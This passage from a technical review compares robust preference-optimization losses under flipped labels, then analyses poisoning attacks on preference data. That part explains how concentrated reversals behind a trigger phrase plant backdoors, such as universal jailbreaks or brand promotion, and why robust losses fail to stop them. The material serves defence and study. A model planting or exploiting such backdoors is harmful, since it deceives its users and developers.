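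Liu and colleagues tested FocalPO without added flips, on UltraFeedback for Mistral-7B and on a related dataset for Llama-3-8B. Compared with DPO, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral. On Arena-Hard the gains were 1.5 and 0.7 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, so only Llama's 6.5-point gain is clearly larger than chance.

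They also tried the reverse, multiplying DPO's loss by 1 − σ(g) to give more weight to pairs that the model ranks against the label. This did worse than DPO. The result supports giving such pairs less weight even when no labels were deliberately flipped, though it doesn't show whether the pairs are mislabeled or just too hard for the model.

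## Label-flip tests that compare the methods side by side

Researchers usually test robust losses by adding label errors on purpose. They take a public preference dataset, treat its labels as correct, and swap the preferred and rejected responses in randomly chosen training pairs, usually 10% to 40% of them. They then train the same starting model on this data with each method. A judge model compares each trained model's responses on held-out prompts with a fixed set of responses. The usual baselines are DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO, as in *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025).

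Runs of one method differ only in how many labels are flipped, so the drop in its score from 0% to 40% flips measures how much the flips hurt it. This requires a run without added flips, which some papers omit. A method that beats DPO by 3 points at every flip rate is better on that dataset, but its lead isn't due to the added flips, which lower both scores equally.

### Errors already in the dataset

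The advertised flip rate is not the true error rate. Suppose 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, about the share reported for Anthropic's dialogues, and a researcher flips a random 40%. Out of 100 pairs, the flips break 30 of the 75 correct labels and repair 10 of the 25 wrong ones. That leaves

25 + 30 − 10 = 45

wrong labels, not 65. A test at 0%, 20%, 30% and 40% flips on this dataset really compares error rates of 25%, 35%, 40% and 45%.

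Errors already in the dataset put rDPO at a disadvantage, because researchers usually set its flip rate to the share of labels they flipped and call this the true rate. If careful annotators would all prefer one response, the 45% total error rate leaves 55% of labels in its favor. Correcting for 40% flips brings the fitted probability back to 0.75, the response's share of labels in the original dataset, while correcting for 45% would bring it to 1. With no added flips, the assumed rate is zero and rDPO is simply DPO, so it cannot gain from removing the old errors, whereas losses that don't need a flip rate can.

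### SymPO on two dialogue datasets

Nishimori and colleagues compared six losses on language models under one setup. They drew 20,000 training pairs and 1,024 test examples from each of two datasets, Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on the preferred responses and then one on the pairs, with β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every method. They gave cDPO and rDPO the actual flip rate, and used ROPO's loss without its trimming or resampling so that the test would compare only losses. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was more helpful than a reference response.

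| Win rate (%) | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO loss | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 0% flips | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Anthropic, 20% | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| Anthropic, 30% | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Anthropic, 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, 0% flips | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
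| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 57.0 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 3.0 points with no added flips. Its lead grew to 5.2 points at 20% flips and was still 5.2 points at 40%, so only about 2 points of the lead come from its greater robustness to flipped labels. On Anthropic's dialogues, the best and worst methods were only 2.5 points apart at 40% flips, and the ramp loss did no better than DPO.

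The spread is smaller on Anthropic's dialogues partly because the same change in odds moves a win rate by fewer points near 80% than near 55%. With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss's odds of winning were 18% higher than DPO's on Anthropic's dialogues and 24% higher on UltraFeedback.

DPO lost only about 5 points on either dataset. With 20,000 pairs in batches of 32, preference training took about 625 updates, which gave the model little time to memorize flipped labels. Nishimori and colleagues also started from a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and Im and Li had found that such a model tolerates more flips. The robust losses therefore had limited room to improve on DPO, unlike in the test on handwritten digits, where 100 epochs of training gave them a lead of 10 points or more.

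The ten random seeds behind each score changed only how the trained model sampled its responses. The researchers trained each model once, so their significance tests don't cover the variation between training runs. The rows without flips give some idea of the remaining noise, because DPO, cDPO and rDPO are the same loss when the assumed flip rate is zero. Their scores in those rows differ by at most 0.2 points.

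The paper's appendix also has errors in two of the baseline losses. It swaps the two weights in the cDPO loss, which would train the model toward the rejected responses when no labels are flipped. cDPO scored the same as DPO without flips, so the code must have used a different formula. In the rDPO loss, the appendix has a minus sign before the second logarithm instead of a plus. The printed loss equals the correct cDPO loss divided by 1 − 2ε, so it has the same best fit as cDPO. The scores don't rule out that the experiments used this version, because rDPO and cDPO never differ by more than 1.3 points. If the experiments did use it, this comparison doesn't test rDPO.

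### Learning a weight for each pair

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) introduces PACMR-DPO, which trains a small network to weight each pair's DPO loss. The network takes the pair's margin and the sum of the model's gains on the two responses, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Earlier methods of this kind needed a set of verified labels to train the network. PACMR-DPO instead translates prompts into Chinese and back into English, then adjusts the weights so that the language model's preference on the reworded prompt matches its preference on the original. It counts only pairs on which the model is at least 60% sure.

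They trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-5.1 compared each model's responses to 800 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the same flipped labels. It judged each pair in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The table gives the win-score, which is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means a draw with DPO.

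| Win-score against DPO | TL;DR, 20% flips | 30% | 40% | Anthropic, 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| IPO | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Fixed weight σ(g) | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
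| PACMR-DPO | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

The win rates in the paper look lower than these scores suggest because ties do not count as wins. With 20% of labels flipped on TL;DR, rDPO won 45% of comparisons with DPO, lost only 13%, and tied the rest.

The fixed-weight row comes from an ablation in which Qu and colleagues replaced the network's output with σ(g). If training treats this weight as a constant, as it does the weights the network outputs, a pair's gradient weight is σ(g)σ(−g), the same as for the sigmoid loss, which is SymPO's main loss. In that case, the row is a second test of that loss by a different group, and the loss beat DPO in all six settings. Its results are also close to Dr. DPO's, as expected, since the two losses have the same best fit at β′ = 1.

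Small batches are unlikely to be the main cause of Dr. DPO's weaker scores at 40% flips. Dr. DPO probably averaged over only four pairs at a time in these runs, which increases the influence of flipped labels. But the fixed weight, which involves no averaging over a batch, lost as much ground at 40%.

With 800 prompts, a difference of less than about 0.05 between two methods could be chance, so PACMR-DPO's lead over the fixed weight is clear in only two settings, TL;DR at 40% flips and Anthropic's dialogues at 30%. It has no clear lead in the hardest setting, Anthropic's dialogues at 40% flips. There the network gave unflipped pairs an average weight of 0.52 and flipped pairs 0.50, so it had hardly learned to tell them apart. It separated them better on TL;DR at 20% flips, where the averages were 0.72 and 0.33.

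The lead also depends on the 60% confidence threshold. Qu and colleagues reported scores for thresholds of 55%, 60% and 70% in the same six settings, and they appear to have chosen 60% from these results. At 70%, PACMR-DPO's score on TL;DR with 20% flips falls from 1.48 to 1.34, level with rDPO. They trained with only one random seed. They also included no run without added flips, so the test can't separate resistance to flips from a general advantage over DPO.

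Qu and colleagues also tested a version that trained the network on verified labels. They built sets of 256 and 512 pairs and corrected a label whenever three language models agreed it was wrong. This version scored slightly higher than PACMR-DPO in one setting and lower or about equal in the rest.

### Weighting single tokens

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights tokens instead of pairs, because a rejected response can contain correct passages and a preferred one can contain mistakes. It ranks every token in a batch by probability, then compares the two responses position by position and lowers the weight wherever the rejected response's token ranks higher than the preferred one's. A wrong label should produce many such positions. The ranking needs no extra model or backward pass.

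The main test trained Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-4B on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, with 30% of the labels flipped. A separate reward model scored the responses, with the score of the model before preference training set to zero. GPT-4 also compared the responses with those from the model before preference training. SamS, the strongest baseline, selects which pairs in each batch to train on.

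| 30% flips | Llama-2-7B, reward | Llama-2-7B, win rate (%) | Qwen3-4B, reward | Qwen3-4B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.66 | 56.8 | 2.18 | 46.3 |
| cDPO | 3.18 | 60.5 | 2.38 | 46.9 |
| rDPO | 3.30 | 62.1 | 2.60 | 50.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 3.39 | 61.6 | 2.69 | 52.5 |
| SamS | 3.68 | 64.8 | 2.84 | 53.8 |
| PORT | 3.82 | 67.6 | 2.98 | 53.6 |

For Qwen3-4B, the reward model scores DPO's responses well above the starting model's, but GPT-4 prefers the starting model's responses more often than not. Both judges rank the methods in a similar order, so the choice of judge affects whether training appears to have helped more than it affects which method appears best.

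PORT's lead may be partly due to tuning. Zhu and colleagues multiplied its weights by a constant of 1.5. The weights multiply the log-probability gains inside the loss, so this is roughly the same as raising β from 0.1 to 0.15. The baselines stayed at 0.1. Zhu and colleagues chose the constant by testing on held-out pairs with correct labels, and 1.5 was the largest value they tried. They report no such search for the baselines.

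They also trained models on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dialogues. A classifier rated the responses to 100 prompts from a safety benchmark as safe or unsafe. With 40% of the labels flipped, 53% of PORT's responses were safe, compared with 48% for Dr. DPO, 44% for rDPO, 43% for cDPO and 38% for DPO. The gap between PORT and Dr. DPO is five responses, about the standard error of either score.

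The GPT-4 win rates for the same runs add little. Across the three flip rates, methods with the same safety rate always have the same win rate to within 0.1 points, a pattern that two separate measurements on 100 prompts would be unlikely to produce. The safety rate is also a poor measure of quality. In the paper's example, the user asks for help pushing a sister into a river, PORT's model replies with a long, unrelated account of Mother's Day, and the classifier rates the answer harmless.

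### Hölder-DPO in other groups' tests

Nishimori and colleagues published SymPO in the same month as Hölder-DPO and did not test Hölder-DPO. Neither Qu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues use it as a baseline, although both papers appeared more than a year later. The only direct evidence for its advantage therefore comes from the tests by Fujisawa and colleagues. These comparisons do support it indirectly, because at its default setting, Hölder-DPO's published loss is symmetric and has the same best fit as the sigmoid loss, which beat DPO in two other groups' tests.

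### The pattern across papers

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested cDPO and plain DPO after flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in a dataset of everyday planning tasks. It measured how often the trained models won against Google's PaLM 2-L. cDPO, trained on soft labels (probabilities instead of a single winner), had a win rate 9 to 10 percentage points lower than plain DPO's at each flip rate.

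The table lists each method's lead over DPO, in points unless the second column gives another unit. The last column is for Dr. DPO combined with the sigmoid loss.

| Test | Measure | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO or sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, film reviews, 40% flips | Reward, in hundredths | −5 | +11 | |
| Wu, Xie and colleagues, Anthropic, 40% | Win rate | −3.3 | +4.5 | +12.7 |
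| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, planning, 30% | Win rate | −8.9 | | |
| Fujisawa and colleagues, OASST1, Ministral-8B, 40% | Win rate | | −0.6 | +2.6 |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback, 40% | Win rate | −1.1 | −0.3 | +5.2 |
| Nishimori and colleagues, Anthropic, 40% | Win rate | +0.1 | +0.1 | +2.5 |
| Qu and colleagues, TL;DR, 40% | Wins minus losses against DPO | −15 | +41 | +37 |
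| Qu and colleagues, Anthropic, 40% | Wins minus losses against DPO | −9 | +22 | +24 |
| Zhu and colleagues, AlpacaFarm, Llama-2-7B, 30% | Win rate | +3.7 | +5.3 | +4.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Anthropic, 40% | Safety rate | +5 | +6 | +10 |

cDPO loses to DPO or ties with it everywhere except in Zhu and colleagues' tests. This includes the paper that introduced rDPO, and it fits the theory, because smoothing weakens preferences that flips have already weakened. rDPO has a better record. It clearly beats DPO in its own paper, in Qu and colleagues' tests and in the Dr. DPO paper, and it came close to the exact flip likelihood in Wang and colleagues' tests. It gained nothing in the comparisons by Nishimori and colleagues and by Fujisawa and colleagues.

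The most consistent result is that Dr. DPO and the sigmoid loss beat DPO in every row that includes them. The size of their lead varies too much to predict. On Anthropic's dialogues with 40% of the labels flipped, it was 12.7 points with Pythia-2.8B and GPT-4 as the judge, but 2.5 points with Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Most of these numbers come from researchers proposing their own method, who had an incentive to tune that method and not the baselines.

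### β, learning rate and training length

Nishimori and colleagues, Qu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues all used β = 0.1 for their DPO-based methods. Using the same β may be unfair, because it affects a redescending loss in a way that it doesn't affect DPO. Suppose an update on other pairs moves a correctly labeled pair's log-probability gains 10 units in the wrong direction. With β = 0.1, the margin falls from 0 to −1, and the sigmoid loss still gives the pair 79% of its starting weight. With β = 0.5, the margin falls to −5, and the pair keeps only 3%. DPO would raise the pair's weight in both cases. The best β for one loss can therefore be a bad choice for another.

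Using the same learning rate for every method raises a similar problem. At the start of training, a pair's gradient weight is 0.25 under the sigmoid loss, 0.5 under DPO and 1 under ROPO. At an assumed flip rate of 40%, it is 0.1 under cDPO and 2.5 under rDPO. Optimizers such as Adam cancel most of this difference in scale, but the learning rate also determines how far the margins move from zero. Near zero, all these losses are almost linear, so their updates are nearly the same apart from scale. A short run at a low learning rate will therefore show smaller differences between methods than a long run at a high one.

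Zhu and colleagues' theory suggests when the methods should begin to perform differently. They derive that, for random flips, lowering the weight of suspicious pairs reduces the error in the average gradient when the flip rate exceeds the average DPO weight of the correctly labeled pairs. That weight starts at 0.5, so at first the condition fails for every flip rate below one half, and reweighting removes more signal than noise. With 20% flips, the condition holds once the average weight falls below 0.2. If all pairs share one margin, this happens at a margin of 1.39, where DPO's own progress on flipped labels also stops.

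Stopping DPO early is therefore a simple alternative to a robust loss, so a fair test would tune the stopping point separately for each method instead of training them all for one epoch. One epoch may be too short for DPO to memorize flipped labels, which hides the benefit of a robust loss, and in other settings it may be too long. When Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on summarization data with 20% of the labels flipped, DPO did best after the first of three epochs.

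### Choosing settings without correct labels

Choosing a stopping point or a β takes validation data, and outside an experiment this data has the same errors as the training set. If a model picks the better response in a share a of pairs, its accuracy on labels with flip rate ε is

ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

When 40% of the validation labels are flipped, the better model still scores higher on average, but a 5-point lead in accuracy shrinks to 1 point. With 1,000 validation pairs, the standard error of each model's accuracy is about 1.6 points, so the comparison would often pick the wrong model.

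Choosing a model by its DPO loss on flipped validation labels is worse, because more data doesn't reduce the bias. The model that reproduces the flipped proportions gets the lowest loss. With 40% flips, a model that gives a unanimous preference a probability of 0.6 will have a lower validation loss than one that gives it 0.99, so choosing this way would rule out a correction that worked.

Published tests mostly avoid the problem by using information that a practitioner lacks. PORT was tuned on correct labels, and tests commonly give cDPO and rDPO the exact share of labels that the researchers flipped. Hölder-DPO can estimate this share, but Fujisawa and colleagues found the estimate accurate only up to a flip rate of 20%, after which it leveled off. The losses differ most at 30% and 40%, where the estimate is least useful.

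### Flips that depend on the pair

Zhu and colleagues also simulated annotators who err more often when two responses are close in quality. They drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model with the reward difference multiplied by a constant α, where a smaller α makes the labels more random. They compared this noise with random flips, both at an overall level of 40%.

| Safe responses (%) | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | PORT |
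|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 38 | 43 | 44 | 48 | 53 |
| More flips on close pairs | 38 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 49 |

DPO's score didn't change, while every robust method lost 3 or 4 points of its lead. The sample of 100 prompts is small, but the result is expected, because noise on close pairs leaves a robust loss less to correct. With α = 0.5, DPO's best fit turns true margins of 1, 2 and 5 into 0.5, 1 and 2.5. All the preferences weaken in proportion, so halving β would give the same trained model as clean labels. Random flips at 20% turn the same margins into 0.57, 0.99 and 1.36. This shrinks strong preferences far more than weak ones, and no choice of β can undo that.

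Errors on clear-cut pairs do much more harm. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) used UltraFeedback's rankings of four responses per prompt. They corrupted the training rankings by swapping the two neighbors with the closest scores or by promoting a lower-ranked response to first place. They measured how well each trained model's ranking agreed with the original on held-out prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With Qwen3-8B, DPO scored 0.32 when trained on the original rankings, 0.28 when every training ranking had its closest neighbors swapped, and 0.04 when every training ranking had the wrong response in first place.

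They also tested two pairwise losses designed for worst-case reweighting of the data, which gives more weight to high-loss pairs. With the same model, both beat DPO by about 0.03 when the errors affected closely ranked responses. When every ranking had the wrong response in first place, both scored below zero, meaning their rankings ran slightly opposite to the correct order.

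## Poisoned preference data: errors chosen by an attacker

Someone who wants a model to misbehave can choose which pairs to corrupt, whereas random flips have no purpose and even the harsher tests in the previous section applied a fixed rule to the whole dataset. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) point out in *PoisonBench* that developers who buy labels from crowdworkers or generate them with another company's model usually cannot trace where each pair came from, which gives an attacker an opportunity to corrupt the data.

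An attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. Backdoors are harder for the losses in this report to handle, because the attacker can place the bad pairs where no correct label contradicts them.

### A flip rate of 0.5% overall and 100% on some prompts

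Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, and a rare phrase appears in the prompts of 500 of them. An attacker reverses the labels of those 500 pairs. The overall flip rate is only 0.5%, far below the rates in the usual tests, but the flip rate among prompts with the phrase is 100%.

The guarantees for random flips require a flip rate below one half wherever the model has to learn a preference, not just on average. The factor 1 − 2ε from the analysis of symmetric losses is 1 for ordinary prompts but −1 for prompts with the attacker's phrase, so on those prompts a model lowers its training loss by getting the true preference wrong. Nishimori and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that both of their flip rates are below one half and the same for every pair.

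Knowing the overall poisoning rate does not help either. With ε set to exactly 0.005, rDPO's gradient weight is 0.005 higher than DPO's and cDPO's is 0.005 lower, so both methods behave almost exactly like DPO.

No method can detect the attack from the labels alone, because the dataset would look the same if people really did prefer the other response whenever a prompt contained the phrase. FA-DPO could in principle assign these prompts a flip rate above one half, but its predictor does not check for phrases.

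An attacker can make the wrong labels on a topic outnumber the correct ones without reversing every label. Reversing 500 labels is enough on any topic with fewer than 1,000 pairs.

### The reversed pairs during training

Every pair starts at a margin of zero, where the gradient of a redescending loss is at or near its largest and a reversed pair gets the same weight as a correct one.

As a simplification, let a be the margin in favor of better responses that the model has learned from the clean pairs, and suppose that it carries over to prompts with the phrase. Let b be what the model has learned about those prompts in particular, in favor of the attacker's response. A clean pair then has a margin of a, and a reversed pair has a margin of b − a. The clean pairs raise a. Only the reversed pairs affect b, and they always raise it. Once b exceeds a, the model prefers the attacker's response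 on prompts with the phrase.

Under DPO this eventually happens. When a is 3 and b is still 0, a reversed pair has a margin of −3 and a weight of 0.95, so b keeps increasing. When b reaches 6, the reversed pair has a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.05, the same as a clean pair that the model has learned well. From then on, any method that uses the margin to judge a label will treat the reversed pair as correct. Trimming by loss keeps it and drops clean pairs that the model fits poorly. RE-PO likewise assigns a probability close to 1 that the reversed label is correct.

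A redescending loss such as the sigmoid may slow this down, because it gives a reversed pair little weight at a margin of −3. The backdoor may therefore never form if a grows well before b. Trimming at that point also works, because the reversed pairs then have some of the highest losses in the dataset.

The outcome depends on what the model learns first, and an attacker can choose a phrase that is easy to recognize. The optimizer also matters. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so parameters that only the reversed pairs affect can still take large steps when their gradients are small.

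Even then, a model with the backdoor fits the data better than a clean one. With very large margins, the clean model has an average sigmoid loss of 0.005, because it gets the 500 reversed labels wrong, while the backdoored model has a loss of zero. The guarantee for Hölder-DPO doesn't rule this out, because it relies on the tail-contamination assumption of Fujisawa and colleagues, which describes a model that has already learned the true preferences.

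### Scattered reversals

Robust losses help much more when the attacker's reversals conflict with many similar clean pairs. Suppose an attacker tries to make the model worse in general by reversing 5,000 of 100,000 pairs, spread evenly so that each wrong label is surrounded by 19 correct ones. At a margin of 3, the reversed pairs carry 51% of the total weight under DPO and 5% under the sigmoid loss.

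However, a symmetric loss favors the response that most labels prefer. If 60% of the labels on a topic are wrong, DPO gives the better response a preference probability of 0.4, and a symmetric loss pushes it toward 0. With an assumed flip rate of 30%, rDPO turns that 0.4 into 0.25. These methods reduce the damage when most labels are correct and increase it when most are wrong, so an attacker gains by concentrating the flipped labels on one topic.

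### How much data the measured attacks needed

The early results come from older models. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a trigger that worked as a general-purpose jailbreak, making the model comply with harmful requests. *GREAT* (2025) reports that this and similar early attacks poisoned 1% to 5% of the data. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, compared DPO with RLHF based on the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, using 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. PPO-based training needed at least 4% poisoned data before a backdoor produced harmful behavior, whereas 0.5% was enough for DPO.

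Fu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 22 models trained with DPO. In one test, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs to make the model mention a chosen brand, politician or political topic whenever a trigger appeared. Averaged over four such targets, the share of triggered responses that mentioned the target rose by 0.7 percentage points for the most resistant model, Yi-1.5-9B, and by 82 points for the most vulnerable, Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, nearly all the models mentioned the target about as often as a clean model did. Larger models were not consistently more resistant to the attack.

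The other test is similar to the 500-pair example, but with ten times the share of pairs poisoned. In it, 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback were reversed, all with a trigger in the prompt, so that the model learned to prefer the less helpful response. On prompts with the trigger, Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 64 after training on clean data and 48 points lower after training on the poisoned data.

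Fu and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of poisoned data can change a model's behavior dramatically, but their fitted curves suggest a smaller effect when the share of poisoned data is very low. In their experiments, the logarithm of the target's frequency rises linearly with that share. By their formulas, 3% poisoned data multiplies the frequency by between 6 and 240, depending on the model and target, but 0.5% multiplies it by only 1.3 to 2.5. For Llama-3-8B and one brand, 0.5% would raise the frequency from 0.06% to 0.12% of responses. Pathmanathan and colleagues found harmful behavior with 0.5% poisoned data, so no single threshold applies to every attack. Attack success also varied with the trigger, from 5% to 97% across eight triggers for Llama-3-8B with the same brand and 3% poisoned data.

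More recent work shows that a model can learn the poisoned pairs without fully adopting the behavior the attacker wants. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the pairs favored responses with a negative stance toward AI. After one epoch of DPO, a Pythia model preferred the poisoned response in 98.7% of those pairs, up from 6.5%. For a Qwen model, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. On new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. Both models still improved on an ordinary helpfulness benchmark, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the attack.

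Some attacks don't flip any labels. In the brand test, the preferred response is an edited version of a good answer and may still be better than the rejected one. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports a strong attack on models that take images as input. It changes only the images, so the preference labels stay correct. A loss designed to detect wrong labels would not detect these attacks.

Poisoning can also happen before preference training. When Fu and colleagues moved the brand attack to the supervised stage that produces the reference model, its average success rate on the small Phi-2 model rose from 4% to 86%. DPO and all its robust versions measure change from that reference model, so they would start with the backdoor already in place.

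### Robust losses under attack

Fu and colleagues also compared preference methods on Llama-2-7B, using reversed pairs with a trigger in Anthropic's dialogues. Averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness, the score on triggered prompts fell by 30.0 points with DPO, 28.6 with rDPO and 22.7 with IPO. They describe rDPO as more vulnerable despite its design, but on these averages it is about level with DPO. The theory predicts this, because rDPO's correction has no correct labels to recover among pairs that are all reversed. IPO did better, perhaps because its squared loss stops raising a margin once it reaches 1/2. But on prompts without the trigger, its scores differed from the clean model's by an average of 11.6 points, compared with 6.5 for DPO.

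Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who can reverse many preference pairs, chosen from anywhere in a dataset. They reversed 30% of 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, and selected the pairs in three ways: at random, by choosing those whose reversal changes the gradient most, and by choosing a set that steers the model toward a target opposite to what it would learn from clean data. The table gives each model's KL divergence from a DPO model trained on clean labels, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt, where zero means no difference.

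| Method | No flips | Random | Largest effect | Steered to a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO, given the true rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming by effect | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a distance penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming by effect, with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

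rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against the steered attack, where it ended up almost four times as far from the clean model as DPO did. Dr. DPO did about as badly. This is the pattern to expect from methods that strengthen whatever the majority of similar labels says, since an attacker with 30% of the labels can make the wrong answer the majority in many places.

The trimming rule, Yang and colleagues' own defense, drops the pairs whose two responses differ most, whatever their labels or losses, because reversing those pairs would change the gradient most. This removes every bad pair when the attacker chooses them by the same measure. In the steered attack, it caught only 42% of them, and the result was slightly worse than DPO's. The distance penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the reference model, helped most there, but it lowers accuracy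 when nobody has tampered with the data. In a smaller experiment on three datasets, the penalized methods were further from the clean model than plain DPO was when only 5% of the labels were reversed.

This experiment used a linear model on fixed text features instead of a fine-tuned language model, and the divergence doesn't measure the quality of the responses. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on data with pairs reversed either at random or by choosing those with the largest difference in reward. rDPO did best against random reversals. Against the chosen ones, Dr. DPO did well at low reversal rates, but the paper's own method, TPO, beat it at higher ones. TPO adds a penalty proportional to the margin when the margin is positive, much as cDPO does for all margins, so the model never becomes certain of any label. A backdoor can still have a large effect, though. If cDPO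 with ε = 0.2 learns a group of fully reversed pairs, their margin settles at 1.39. With β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the attacker's response over the better one by about a million.

No published work appears to test cDPO, ROPO, SymPO or Hölder-DPO against targeted poisoning. The Dr. DPO result is the nearest evidence for SymPO, because Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 has the same best fit as the sigmoid loss and Yang and colleagues averaged over batches of 25,600 pairs.

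A useful test would fine-tune the same language model with each loss on the same poisoned data, once with the reversals concentrated on prompts with a trigger and once with the same number scattered across the dataset. It would measure behavior with and without the trigger, as Fu and colleagues and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) do. It would record the margins of the poisoned pairs throughout training, to show whether a redescending loss blocks the backdoor or only delays it. It would need several triggers, because attack success varies so much between them. The researchers would have to choose each method's settings without knowing about the attack, as a real developer would.

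### Guarantees for arbitrary corruption

Some guarantees hold however the attacker chooses the pairs, provided the number of pairs is limited. Yang and colleagues prove one for their trimming rule. They show that if the attacker reverses at most K of N pairs and the user trims K pairs, the average gradient stays within a fixed distance of the clean one. Dividing that distance by the curvature of the loss bounds how far the attack can move the trained parameters. The proof assumes a linear model, parameters that stay within a limited region, and positive curvature in every direction that training uses.

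The guarantee is weak against a rare trigger because the curvature can be very small. Suppose that β = 1, that the features of the two responses differ by a vector of length 1 in every pair, and that K is 0.5% of N. The gradient can then be off by at most 0.015. But in a direction that only the trigger pairs vary in, the curvature is at most 0.25 × 0.005 = 0.00125, so the bound on the parameter shift is at least 0.015 / 0.00125 = 12. This would allow the margins of the trigger pairs to move by 12. Reversing a learned margin from 5 to −5 takes a shift of only 10, so the guarantee does not rule out a completely successful backdoor.

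In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues allow an attacker to change a share ε of the data in any way, including the responses. Their method first fits a reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood, keeping the pairs to which the model assigns the highest probability, much like ROPO's trimming. It then looks for a policy that does well under every reward model that remains plausible. They assume that rewards and the environment's transitions are linear functions of known features, and that the data covers those features well enough.

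With the strongest coverage assumption, the bound on the reward shortfall grows almost in proportion to ε/ξ, where ξ measures how much the data varies in its least-covered direction. A trigger that appears in 0.5% of the pairs makes ξ about as small as ε, so the bound no longer limits the shortfall. Weaker assumptions give bounds that grow with √ε or ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.005 these are 0.07 and 0.27, before multiplying by factors that depend on the problem's size.

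These guarantees also concern the average reward. If a trigger appears in 0.5% of prompts and the model fails on all of them, the average falls by at most 0.5% of the reward's range. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt and make the model fail each time.

R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treats wrong labels as rare outliers. It gives each pair a correction δ and minimizes

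−log σ(g + δ) + λ|δ|,

where λ sets the price of a correction. The best δ is zero while DPO's weight σ(−g) is below λ. Above that, δ grows just enough to hold the weight at λ, so R3M's gradient weight is the smaller of σ(−g) and λ. The weight therefore has a lower limit than DPO's but is not redescending. Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, along with other technical conditions. An attacker who keeps poisoning 0.5% of the pairs as the dataset grows violates that condition.

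## Annotators who disagree: when the noise is a minority view

Most of the methods so far treat a label that goes against the majority as a mistake, which training should discount. But the label may be the honest choice of someone who wanted a different kind of answer, and discounting it then removes that person's opinion from the model.

### Why the labels can't separate error from opinion

Suppose every careful annotator prefers response A to response B, and errors flip 20% of the labels. A then wins 80% of the labels. A also wins 80% if nobody makes mistakes but a fifth of annotators prefer B, or if 90% of annotators prefer A and errors flip 12.5% of the labels.

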